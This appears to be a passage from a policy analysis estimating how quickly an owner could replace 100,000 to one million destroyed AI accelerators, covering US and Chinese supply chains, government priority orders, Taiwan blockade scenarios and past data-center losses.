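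The US government can get goods from a foreign factory by pressing the company that owns it, as it did with 3M. In April 2020 the Trump administration invoked the Defense Production Act and pressed 3M to send more masks to the United States. Within days, 3M agreed to import 166.5 million over three months, mainly from its plant in China, after the Chinese government permitted initial exports. 3M resisted a request to stop supplying Canada and Latin America, and kept exporting there. Nvidia is in a weaker position than 3M was, because it doesn't own the factories that make its chips.

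### How much resistance to expect

These cases suggest that priority can work quickly when a US company already controls the goods. Nvidia would have more than enough accelerators, a clear legal duty to put the order first, and protection from most lawsuits. Other customers would face only a small delay if they shared it evenly. A company that objects can appeal or ask the Commerce Department for an exception, but it normally has to comply while it waits for a decision.

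But the customers who lost accelerators would be among the richest companies in the world, and they might also have claims to priority. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all run services for the US government. If they obtained DO ratings for their own orders, Nvidia would have to give those orders the same priority as the owner's. When two such orders conflict, the one with the earlier required delivery date comes first, regardless of which was received first. Ratings therefore become much less useful as more buyers get them.

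An attack would strengthen the owner's case for priority but could also create more competing claims. Several companies might lose clusters at once, while the Pentagon was using ratings to buy electronics for weapons. The government would then have to choose among its own priorities. A DX rating would put the owner ahead of DO-rated orders, but it would be hard to justify for a commercial cluster when the military was short of equipment.

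Who objected would depend on where the diverted accelerators had been going. Taking them from other US cloud companies would cause a domestic dispute. If they came from customers in Europe or Japan, the United States might appear to be using an emergency to help its own AI companies, which could make those governments less willing to help with substrates or memory.

For a loss of 100,000 accelerators, the US government could avoid most of these conflicts by taking finished chips from several large American customers for a few weeks. It could do that without TSMC's help. The main uncertainty is political, because officials would have to decide that this owner's loss mattered more than the delays to the other customers.

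### Paying for more capacity or a public reserve

Adding production capacity depends more on money than on legal orders. Companies need special permission to use rated orders for machines that expand a factory. Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government offer loans, purchases and other incentives to companies that increase production. In October 2026 the Trump administration said it would use the Act's funding to raise US fuel output, though CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that experts were skeptical.

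New packaging lines would take about 11 months to produce their first accelerators, so Title III wouldn't help much with an urgent replacement. It could help a government buy a reserve of accelerators in advance, since the Act's definition of national defense includes stockpiling.

A reserve of 100,000 B300s would cost $4.3 billion at the 2025 price and would almost certainly need its own appropriation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fund behind Title III can carry over only $750 million in uncommitted money each year, enough for about 17,000 B300s. H.R. 7688 would raise that limit to $2 billion, enough for about 47,000. Current law also generally requires an act of Congress for purchases totaling more than $50 million to fix a particular shortage, although the president can waive some requirements in an emergency.

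A stockpile of accelerators would also lose value quickly. If the government had stored 100,000 H100s in 2024, it would have spent at least $2.5 billion on chips that now match the computing power of only about 40,000 B300s. Governments can avoid leaving chips idle by running them as a public cluster and lending it out after a disaster. South Korea plans to buy up to 50,000 Nvidia GPUs for public use. It could lend these out in an emergency, but researchers and companies would then lose access to them.

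A rotating reserve would be cheaper. The government could pay Nvidia to keep 100,000 finished accelerators in stock, continually selling the oldest and replacing them with new ones from the factory. The stock would never be more than a few weeks old. Building it up would delay other customers once, by four to seven days of Nvidia's output. Nvidia would have about $700 million tied up in parts. Financing that at 10 percent interest would cost about $70 million a year, plus storage and whatever Nvidia charged for delaying the sales. The owner of a destroyed cluster could then receive replacements as soon as it had somewhere to put them, without taking any from another customer.

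## Replacement when normal supply is cut off

The owner of a B300 cluster can draw on the most productive accelerator supply chain in the world. A Chinese owner mostly can't, and nobody could if a war or blockade stopped shipments from Taiwan or South Korea. In both cases R, the output rate in the replacement formula, is much smaller. A government can change a buyer's share of output within weeks, but raising total output takes much longer.

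### A cluster in China

US export controls and Chinese policy keep most Nvidia chips out of China, so a Chinese owner depends mainly on Huawei for replacements. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold about 112,500 Ascend accelerators a quarter in early 2024. In 2025, Huawei made about 200,000 a quarter, so 100,000 were about 46 days of output. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million, or 375,000 a quarter, which is close to the number Huawei itself expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. At that rate, 100,000 Ascends are about 24 days of output.

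Huawei looks much further behind when output is measured in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, while the 5.9 million accelerators it expects from Nvidia amount to 23 million. Matching 100,000 B300s would take all of Huawei's output for 105 days, or all of Nvidia's for four days. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls limit its most important ways of improving.

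Huawei's output is also divided among chips that can't fully replace one another. These are Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026.

| Chip | Output in 2026 | Source of memory | Days of output equal to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 49 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 85 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Mostly Chinese HBM, some smuggled | 114 |
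| All three | 1,500,000 | | 24 |

The 950PR is the easiest to get, but Huawei designed it for "prefill," the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory speed. Generating the answer requires much faster memory, because the chip reads the model's parameters repeatedly, and the 950PR's memory is only 40 percent as fast as the 950DT's. An owner who lost a general-purpose cluster could use 950PRs for part of the cluster's work but would want 950DTs for the rest.

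Newer Ascends don't reduce the number of chips needed, whereas newer Nvidia chips usually do. An Ascend 910C equals about 0.76 H100-equivalents and an Ascend 950 only about 0.5, so replacing 100,000 Ascend 910Cs would take about 150,000 Ascend 950s.

### Logic dies from SMIC

Huawei got many of the 910C's logic dies from TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei used a shell company in 2024 to buy about $500 million of wafers despite US export controls. It now depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry.

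SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, so it has to print its finest layers in several exposures, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin.

Yield probably explains why Huawei made the 950's two dies smaller, at about 400 square millimeters each instead of 665. In the simplest model, the share of dies that work is

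Y = e^(−D × A)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters. If 70 percent of those chips worked, the same defect rate would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies working. It would also give yields of about 18 percent at 665 square millimeters and 35 percent at 400. More of the smaller dies fit on a wafer too, so SMIC would get over three times as many good ones.

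At a 35 percent yield, a wafer holding about 140 of these dies would supply roughly 25 accelerators. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of Huawei's packages fail, which leaves 20. An order for 100,000 Ascend 950s would then require about 5,000 wafers, the same number as an order for 100,000 B300s, but would provide only a fifth of the computing power.

SMIC doesn't publish its capacity for these wafers. Outside estimates put it at tens of thousands of wafers a month, some of which are used for phone chips and other companies' accelerators. If those estimates are right, SMIC could make the dies for a replacement order within weeks if it prioritized the order. Epoch AI thinks memory is the tighter limit for now.

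### Memory after the stockpile

In the few months before the US restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each.

Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the stockpiled memory stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It estimates that Huawei then made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Allowing for failed packages, those chips used 7.6 million stacks, and the remaining 2.8 million were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei probably used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025, which saved enough stacks for another 150,000 910Cs.

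An order for 100,000 910Cs would need a million HBM stacks. Huawei could easily have filled it from its stockpile at the start of 2026, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The stockpiled HBM also can't be used in the 950DT, which needs newer and faster memory. An owner who loses a cluster in December 2026 would therefore depend mostly on Chinese HBM, plus whatever Huawei can smuggle in.

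Most of that HBM has to come from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, estimates that CXMT will increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A smaller company, XMC, adds about a tenth as much. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's share of this memory is enough for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026.

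That is a yearly total, and production should be fastest at the end of the year. If CXMT's wafer starts rose steadily and finished accelerators followed five months later, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would be making about 40,000 950DTs a month from Chinese memory by December. Replacing 100,000 accelerators would take all of that output for two and a half months. By May 2027, production would be fast enough to replace them in about six weeks.

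These estimates may be too optimistic. Five months is shorter than the roughly eight months Nvidia's suppliers seem to need to make and package HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei hadn't named the source of the HBM it ships. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as volume production. The memory for 240,000 950DTs, including packaging losses, comes to about 29 million gigabytes, which the rest of the world makes in three or four days.

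CXMT has also begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's B300, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cited a Reuters report that CXMT planned to start production within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT needs roughly two to three and a half times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of usable memory. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) attributed the decision to China's memory shortage, which restrictions on imported equipment make harder to fix. A company with easier access to foreign memory would probably have waited for better yields.

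### State direction, imports and rented capacity

Chinese customers already want more accelerators than Huawei can make. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling accelerators abroad. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans a one-gigawatt data center that Huawei can't equip from inventory. Judging by the power that Huawei's Ascend accelerators use elsewhere, a site that size would hold about 600,000 of them, or almost five months of Huawei's 2026 output.

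An owner receiving 10 percent of Huawei's output would wait about 243 days for 100,000 chips, not counting production latency or installation, compared with 41 to 73 days for an owner receiving 10 percent of Nvidia's.

China's government could shorten that wait more easily than Washington could. SMIC, CXMT, Huawei and the companies that package Huawei's chips are all in mainland China, so officials can pressure the companies at every stage of production. They already tell domestic technology companies which accelerators to use. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has told them to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad and to keep any H200s they order in China.

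If officials gave one owner everything Huawei made, 100,000 accelerators would take 24 days of output instead of 243. They could also give Huawei the HBM that CXMT would otherwise sell to rival designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba. Epoch AI assumes that those rivals get a quarter of CXMT's HBM, so Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM would rise by nearly 30 percent. Finally, officials could move accelerators that are already running. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and 100,000 would be 11 percent of them.

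Imports could add more than any of this, if the US government allowed them. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Replacing 100,000 lost 910Cs would take only about 76,000 H200s. But at Nvidia's recent rate of sales to China, buying that many would take more than six months, and each sale needs a US license. Washington would be very unlikely to approve more sales if it blamed China for a crisis, or if China blamed Washington for the loss.

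Renting is probably the fastest option. The US government doesn't limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent from cloud providers, even on Blackwell chips, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how much Chinese companies rent now. Matching 100,000 910Cs would take about 30,000 B300s, or about 1 percent of the accelerators that Nvidia expected specialist AI clouds to have by the end of 2026. An internet company could use the rented chips to serve customers or train a model, but a government agency or military laboratory couldn't safely send its data abroad. The US government could also stop the rentals at any time.

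### The Horinger site

Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, is close in size to the hypothetical cluster. It has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Together, these chips have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world.

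Cottier and Bye worked this out from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building to estimate how much power its computers could use, and looked for moving fans and water vapor to see which buildings were running. They then assumed the buildings were filled with the chips Huawei had been selling four months earlier. The method can't identify the chips directly, so the 90 percent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

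China has a larger site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts a campus in the same region at 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 11 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

The gap in production is even larger. Huawei would need 34 days of its total 2026 output to match Horinger's computing power, while Nvidia could match Colossus 2 in about 18 days. The Chinese site would therefore take about twice as long to replace, although it has only a fourteenth of Colossus 2's computing power. If its owner accepted only 950DTs, the owner would need about 160,000, half of Huawei's expected production for the year.

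Replacing the building could take longer than replacing the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) found that earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. A similar Huawei building in Wuhu took an estimated 550 days. Epoch AI allows about three months to install servers once a building is complete, so an owner with a finished, empty building would avoid most of the delay.

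### If Taiwan or South Korea stopped shipping

An American owner would be worse off than a Chinese one if the normal supply chain broke at a point that nobody else could replace quickly.

| Step in making a B300 | If Taiwan stops shipping | If South Korea stops shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Only TSMC's Arizona plant continues | Little change |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung continue; Micron loses its Taiwanese plants | Only Micron continues |
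| Packaging | Nearly all of it stops | TSMC continues; Amkor loses its Korean plants |
| Substrates | Japanese and Korean suppliers continue | Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers continue |
| Racks | Plants in Mexico and the United States continue until parts run out | Little change |

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 85 to 95 percent of the world's capacity to make logic chips at 5 nanometers and below. The rest belongs mainly to Samsung and Intel, whose factories couldn't start making the B300 right away because Nvidia designed the chip's dies for a TSMC process. Moving them to another company's process would mean redesigning the circuits, testing them and waiting for the first wafers, which normally takes well over a year.

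TSMC's Arizona plant could supply the dies. Apple and AMD would want its wafers too, but at the output TSMC originally planned, a quarter of one month's wafers would be enough for the replacement order.

Packaging would be the main obstacle, since TSMC's Arizona packaging plants won't reach mass production until about 2028. Amkor's plants in South Korea are the most obvious alternative. If they could process 5,000 CoWoS-L wafers a month, a figure invented for illustration, they would package about 76,000 B300s a month, or 2,500 a day. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Nvidia implies roughly 16,000 accelerators a day.

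Japan could supply substrates, chemicals and some of Micron's memory, but TSMC's first factory there makes older kinds of chips. Europe makes the lithography machines that every advanced factory needs, but these would matter more for building new factories than for filling an order.

Losing South Korea would take longer to affect production. TSMC could keep packaging accelerators with Nvidia's stock of memory, which in January 2026 was enough for about a month of production. After that, Nvidia would depend on Micron, which had roughly a fifth of the HBM market in 2025. If the world normally makes 8 to 10 million gigabytes of HBM a day, Micron would need 15 to 18 days to make enough for 100,000 B300s, and every other accelerator designer would be trying to buy the same memory.

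### How long a stoppage could last

A blockade could stop Taiwan's factories without damaging them. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and gets almost half its electricity from natural gas. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025) describes 26 war games of a Chinese blockade, run for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank. It found that Taiwan's natural gas would run out in about 10 days and its coal in about seven weeks if no more arrived. TSMC alone uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so the government would have to choose between powering chip factories and powering homes, hospitals and defense.

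Chip factories are hard to stop and restart. A sudden loss of power can ruin the wafers inside machines, and engineers have to recalibrate the machines before restarting production. Past earthquakes give some idea of how long a restart takes.

| Event | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Taiwan, April 2024 | TSMC had over 70 percent of its machines running within 10 hours |
| Taiwan, September 1999 | Chip factories in Hsinchu took about two weeks to recover most of their production |
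| Japan, April 2016 | Sony's image sensor plant in Kumamoto took about three and a half months to resume full operation |
| Japan, March 2011 | Renesas' Naka plant restarted after almost three months and needed more than six to restore supply |

TSMC recovered quickly from the 2024 earthquake, partly because it had designed its buildings for earthquakes and partly because power, roads and suppliers kept working. It still had to scrap some wafers. After a smaller earthquake near its Tainan factories in January 2025, TSMC estimated its losses at about 5.3 billion Taiwan dollars ($160 million). Those losses were small for TSMC, but a customer whose wafers were scrapped halfway through fabrication would have lost seven weeks.

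The Japanese cases better indicate what would happen after serious damage. Carmakers and other customers sent thousands of people to help repair the Naka plant, and outside suppliers could deliver new parts. Taiwan might get neither kind of help during a war.

Even a short blockade could interrupt the supply of new accelerators for months. If factories closed for eight weeks, needed four more to restart, and lost all their unfinished wafers, the first new B300s would come out of testing 24 weeks later, about 36 weeks after the blockade began. If the factories recovered at the same speed as Naka, the gap would be about 44 weeks. If fighting destroyed the factories, the gap would last for years. BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's foundry capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion.

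### Why priority loses its force

A rated order, or a command from the Chinese government, raises the owner's share of output. That share can't exceed 100 percent, so getting N accelerators takes at least N/R days of production, where R is total daily output.

| Nvidia's output per day | Days for 100,000 with a 10 percent share | Days with all output |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 (normal in 2026) | 63 | 6 |
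| 2,500 (the Amkor example) | 400 | 40 |
| 160 (1 percent of normal) | 6,250 | 625 |
| None | never | never |

At normal output, even a modest increase in the owner's share of production saves weeks and hardly affects other customers. At 2,500 accelerators a day, the owner would need the entire output for 40 days to replace its losses about as fast as a favored customer normally would. Priority would also be harder to get, because every cloud company, government agency and army would be asking for the same chips.

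Priority would still work on accelerators that had already left the factories in Taiwan. Racks take about three weeks to assemble, test and ship, so at normal output about 340,000 accelerators are between the final test and a customer's building at any time. Some are in Mexico or the United States. Nvidia also holds finished chips, though it doesn't publish where. A government that acted in the first few weeks could probably find 100,000, but once customers had installed the accelerators in transit or in stock, it would have to take computers already in use. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia sold more than 10 million accelerators in 2025 and 2026 together, so 100,000 would be about 1 percent of that total.

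If OpenAI lost 15 percent of its computing power and nobody could buy new accelerators, the shortfall would stay at 15 percent instead of shrinking as the company grew. Rivals elsewhere in the US supply chain couldn't expand either, so they would keep their lead over OpenAI but not extend it.

Chinese companies might be able to extend their supply of accelerators. Huawei's logic and much of its memory come from mainland factories, and its 2026 output averages about 2,400 H100-equivalents a day. Nvidia normally produces 63,000 a day, but it could add fewer than Huawei if packaging in Taiwan stopped and nothing replaced it. China's factories depend on foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals, though, and a war over Taiwan would probably cut off many of these.

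## Peacetime and emergency replacement compared

A large Nvidia customer that lost 100,000 accelerators could refill the cluster in about three months by sending its own incoming deliveries there. Restoring its total computing power to what it would have been without the loss would take about five months with a government order, or about six if Nvidia agreed to put the company first. A company with no existing orders would wait about a year and a half.

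These are middle estimates for an owner in the United States whose suppliers are undamaged and who has an empty building with enough power and cooling. The building is a big assumption because the chips need so much power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the power draw of an AI data center at roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so 100,000 B300s need about 280 megawatts and one million need 2.8 gigawatts. If the owner had to order new transformers, that alone could add more than two years, according to *Data Centers at Risk*, an article from the US think tank FPRI.

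### Assumptions behind the scenarios

The formula for replacement time needs one change here, because accelerators can arrive faster than technicians can install them:

T = W + L + the larger of N/(s × R) and N/I + D

I is the number of accelerators technicians can install each day. As before, W is the wait, L the production time, N the number lost, s the owner's share of output, R daily output and D the time for the last batch.

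The newest evidence for R is Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, which implies between 14,000 and 24,000 accelerators a day. The middle case uses 19,000. Even 14,000 is a little above the rate a year earlier. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, which is the computing power of about 12,700 B300s a day.

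The scenarios hold output constant, since suppliers could add little output in time to help. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), chip manufacturers also hesitate to expand quickly because they overbuilt in past booms.

Installation speed is easier to estimate than it was when Colossus 1 was the main example. Epoch AI's records of individual sites show that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, added about 260,000 H100-equivalents in 60 days between late March and late May 2026. That is slightly more than the computing power of 100,000 B300s, or about 1,700 B300s a day. Colossus 2 added the equivalent of about 1,300 B300s a day between January and April. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin went from nothing to 450,000 H100-equivalents in 78 days, or nearly 2,300 B300s a day, though technicians may have started filling the racks some time before that period began.

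The middle case therefore assumes 1,500 accelerators a day at each site. The fast case uses 2,500, and the slow case uses 1,100, which is close to xAI's pace in 2024. An owner rebuilds at one site after losing 100,000 accelerators, at two after losing 500,000, and at four after losing a million.

The remaining assumptions depend on how the owner gets its chips. Each cell gives the values for the low, middle and high estimates of replacement time.

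| Route | Days until the first accelerator is available (W + L) | Share of Nvidia's output | Days to get the last batch running |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buyer joins the queue | 240 / 365 / 425 | 5 / 3 / 2 percent | 28 / 42 / 56 |
| Owner diverts its own deliveries | 0 / 7 / 14 | 15 / 10 / 5 percent | 14 / 21 / 28 |
| Nvidia voluntarily gives priority | 7 / 86 / 228 | 20 / 10 / 5 percent | 28 / 42 / 56 |
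| Government orders priority | 7 / 30 / 146 | 50 / 25 / 10 percent | 28 / 42 / 56 |

The new buyer's waits are based on the 2023 shortage, when lead times reached 8 to 11 months, and on Nvidia's forecast that the present shortage will last at least another 14 months. A lead time already includes production, so the estimate adds nothing for L.

An owner who diverts its own deliveries can start almost at once, and the last batch takes less time because manufacturers have already built the racks. Amazon's planned 250,000 GPUs a quarter are about 14 percent of Nvidia's output at the middle rate, so any buyer could expect at most about 15 percent.

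If Nvidia gives priority voluntarily, the middle case allows 30 days to reach an agreement and 56 days for accelerators just entering packaging. Nvidia would probably find it easier to delay other customers' later deliveries than to take chips those customers were about to receive. In the slow case, the agreement takes 60 days and TSMC has to start new wafers, which adds 168 days if memory is on hand. In the fast case, Nvidia hands over finished chips within a week.

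A government order can cover chips that are already finished, so the middle case allows 30 days for officials and suppliers to act and adds no production time. The slow case allows 90 days for approval and another 56 days for packaging.

### How long each route takes

| Route | Kind of replacement | 100,000 lost | 500,000 lost | One million lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buyer joins the queue | Gross and net | 12 / 19 / 28 months | 23 / 42 / 75 months | 36 / 71 / 133 months |
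| Owner diverts its own deliveries | Gross | 2 / 3 / 6 months | 5 / 10 / 25 months | 10 / 18 / 48 months |
| Owner diverts its own deliveries | Net | Never | Never | Never |
| Nvidia voluntarily gives priority | Gross and net | 2 / 6 / 14 months | 5 / 13 / 33 months | 8 / 22 / 56 months |
| Government orders priority | Gross and net | 2 / 5 / 10 months | 4 / 8 / 18 months | 4 / 9 / 30 months |

The low estimates combine every favorable assumption and the high estimates every unfavorable one, so most real cases should fall well inside the range.

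As an example, take the middle estimate for voluntary priority after a loss of 100,000 accelerators. Nvidia and the owner need 30 days to agree, and packaging and testing take 56 days, so the first accelerator is ready on day 86. Nvidia then supplies 10 percent of 19,000, or 1,900 a day, which would deliver the whole order in 53 days. But technicians can install only 1,500 a day, so they need 67 days. The last batch needs another 42 days for rack assembly, shipping, installation and burn-in:

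30 + 56 + 67 + 42 = 195 days, or about 6.4 months

In the middle case, replacement takes 56 days less under a government order, entirely because finished chips are used. The larger share of output doesn't help, because installers can't keep up with it. If Nvidia voluntarily handed over finished chips within 30 days, the owner would recover just as quickly as with a government order.

To replace 100,000 accelerators, the government would need to divert only 1,500 a day, about 8 percent of Nvidia's output, to keep the installers fully occupied. Replacing one million would take a quarter of Nvidia's output for about seven months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. If that pattern continued and the government took chips only from US data centers, those sites would lose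 about a third of their deliveries during those seven months. The other cloud companies seem very unlikely to accept that for the sake of one competitor.

After a loss of 100,000 accelerators, an owner could refill the site fastest by using its own deliveries, but this would leave its other sites short. It could then send the extra accelerators to those sites when they arrive. In the middle case with voluntary priority, gross replacement would take about three months and net replacement about six.

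Combining an owner's own deliveries with a government order helps more after a larger loss. An owner who lost one million accelerators could refill its sites in about seven months using both, compared with 18 months using its own deliveries alone. Getting a million extra accelerators would still take about nine months.

Few companies could afford a million accelerators. At the 2025 price, one million B300s would cost $43 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so buying a million would take more than a year of spending at that rate. Replacing 100,000 would take less than half a quarter's spending.

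Growing output would shorten the longest waits for an owner that only wanted its computing power back. In the middle case, a new buyer that lost a million accelerators would wait almost six years, but only about three if its share came from a market growing 2.5-fold a year.

An owner who lost 100,000 older H100s would also recover sooner, because it would need only about 40,000 B300s to replace them. In the middle case, it could install that many from its own deliveries in under two months, or get them through a government order in a little over three months.

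For an owner serving customers, completion dates also overstate how much work is lost, because the cluster resumes work before it is full. In the middle case with a government order, the cluster is completely idle for 72 days and then fills steadily over the next 67, so the owner loses as much computing as it would if the whole cluster were down for about 105 days. The equivalent loss is 161 days with voluntary priority and 495 days for a new buyer.

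### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the middle case for voluntary priority and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | 100,000 lost | One million lost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 195 days | 654 days |
| Owner gets 20 percent of output instead of 10 | 195 days | 391 days |
| Owner gets 5 percent of output | 233 days | 1,181 days |
| Nvidia supplies finished chips | 139 days | 598 days |
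| TSMC has to start new wafers | 307 days | 766 days |
| Faster installation | 167 days | 640 days |
| Slower installation | 233 days | 668 days |

The installation rows change both the daily pace and the time for the last batch, using the fast and slow values given above.

The number of accelerators destroyed has the largest effect on the wait. Losing ten times as many adds 459 days. The wait doesn't grow tenfold, because the agreement, packaging and final batch take the same time for any order, and because the owner of a million accelerators rebuilds at four sites.

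Of the factors the owner or Nvidia can influence, how far along the chips are in production has the largest effect on the time needed to replace 100,000 accelerators. Replacement takes from 139 days with finished chips to 307 days with new wafers. If the manufacturers also had to make the memory from scratch, it would take 377 days.

At this scale, raising the owner's share above 8 percent would do little to speed up replacement, because the extra accelerators would pile up waiting for installers. With a 2 percent share, the owner would wait 391 days.

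The owner's share of Nvidia's output matters most after a loss of one million accelerators. Doubling that share saves almost nine months, and halving it adds more than 17 months. Technicians at four sites can install 6,000 accelerators a day, so extra chips keep speeding up recovery until the owner gets about 32 percent of Nvidia's output. Using finished chips instead of those entering packaging saves only 56 days of a wait of well over a year.

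Installation may take longer than even the slow case assumes. When Epoch AI estimates how much computing power is running, it allows a quarter between the sale of a chip and its use. By that method, about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. If the last batch took 13 weeks to install instead of six, the middle estimate for 100,000 accelerators would rise from 195 days to 244. But Epoch AI's figure covers the whole market, including customers whose buildings weren't ready, so a quarter is probably too long for an owner with an empty, powered building.

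### Published estimates of replacement time

The debate over sabotaging AI projects contains very few estimates to compare with these. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrence strategy that rests partly on the premise that AI infrastructure is expensive, exposed and slow to replace. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that the strategy would succeed, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend it against critics. Neither side seems to have published an estimate of how long it would take to replace a given number of accelerators.

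The premise that replacement is slow holds for a company with no place in Nvidia's queue, and for almost anyone who loses a million accelerators. It's much weaker for a large buyer that loses 100,000, which could have its main site running again in about three months. That buyer would still be short of computing power overall, but it could choose which projects had to wait.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats "breakout times," roughly how long a country would need to develop dangerous AI after abandoning an agreement not to, as an open research question. It asks how dismantling data centers, chips or chip production could lengthen them. It also warns that they could be very short, even with little computing power, if a country already had AI that could automate AI research. In that case, a developer might not need to replace the whole cluster before its work became dangerous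 again, and the completion times above would overstate the delay.

The closest published figure is the nine months that Huang gave for restarting H20 production. In the slow case for voluntary priority, the owner gets its first new accelerator after about seven and a half months. A somewhat shorter wait makes sense because Nvidia still has B300 production lines running.

### Real losses of computing equipment

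No publicly known fire or attack has destroyed an AI cluster with close to 100,000 accelerators. Smaller losses of ordinary servers can still show how owners recover.

In March 2021 a fire destroyed a data center in Strasbourg owned by the French company OVHcloud and damaged another next to it. The destroyed building had room for about 30,000 servers. OVHcloud makes its own servers, and within days its founder, Octave Klaba, said the company would build thousands of replacements over the following weeks. The company also offered customers machines at its other sites.

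That was much faster than most of the times in the table, but OVHcloud had advantages that the owner of an Nvidia cluster would lack. It assembled the servers itself from standard processors and memory, and it could send all of them to the affected customers. The closest equivalent for AI accelerators is an owner diverting its own deliveries. Klaba's promise was also a production plan, so it doesn't show when the last customer had a working replacement. Some customers never recovered their data because they had no backup outside Strasbourg.

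South Korea's experience suggests that early estimates of recovery time can be much too optimistic. On September 26, 2025, a battery fire at the government's data center in Daejeon took 709 public systems offline. The fire destroyed the equipment for 96 of them, reportedly about 740 servers and other machines. Officials first expected to rebuild those 96 systems at a center in Daegu in about four weeks. The government took about three months to restore all the affected systems.

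Those three months are a poor measure of hardware replacement time, because 740 machines are a tiny order for the server industry. Engineers also had to clean equipment that had survived, recover data and rebuild software that many agencies depended on. An AI developer would have less of this work if it had copies of its models and data elsewhere. But it would have to restart a system in which thousands of accelerators depend on one another, and the table includes no extra time for software problems.

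Data centers have also become targets in war. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. It warned that recovery would be prolonged and advised customers to move their work to other regions. Amazon didn't say at the time how many servers it had lost, so the attacks can't be used to check the hardware estimates.

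Ukraine moved intelligence and targeting data to cloud services when Russian missiles threatened its command systems, and FPRI says operations continued with minimal disruption. Ukraine recovered quickly because cloud companies abroad already had servers running and could make room for its work. But replacing an AI cluster takes far more spare capacity than moving government data, and a developer that needed 100,000 accelerators would be asking for machines other customers were already using.
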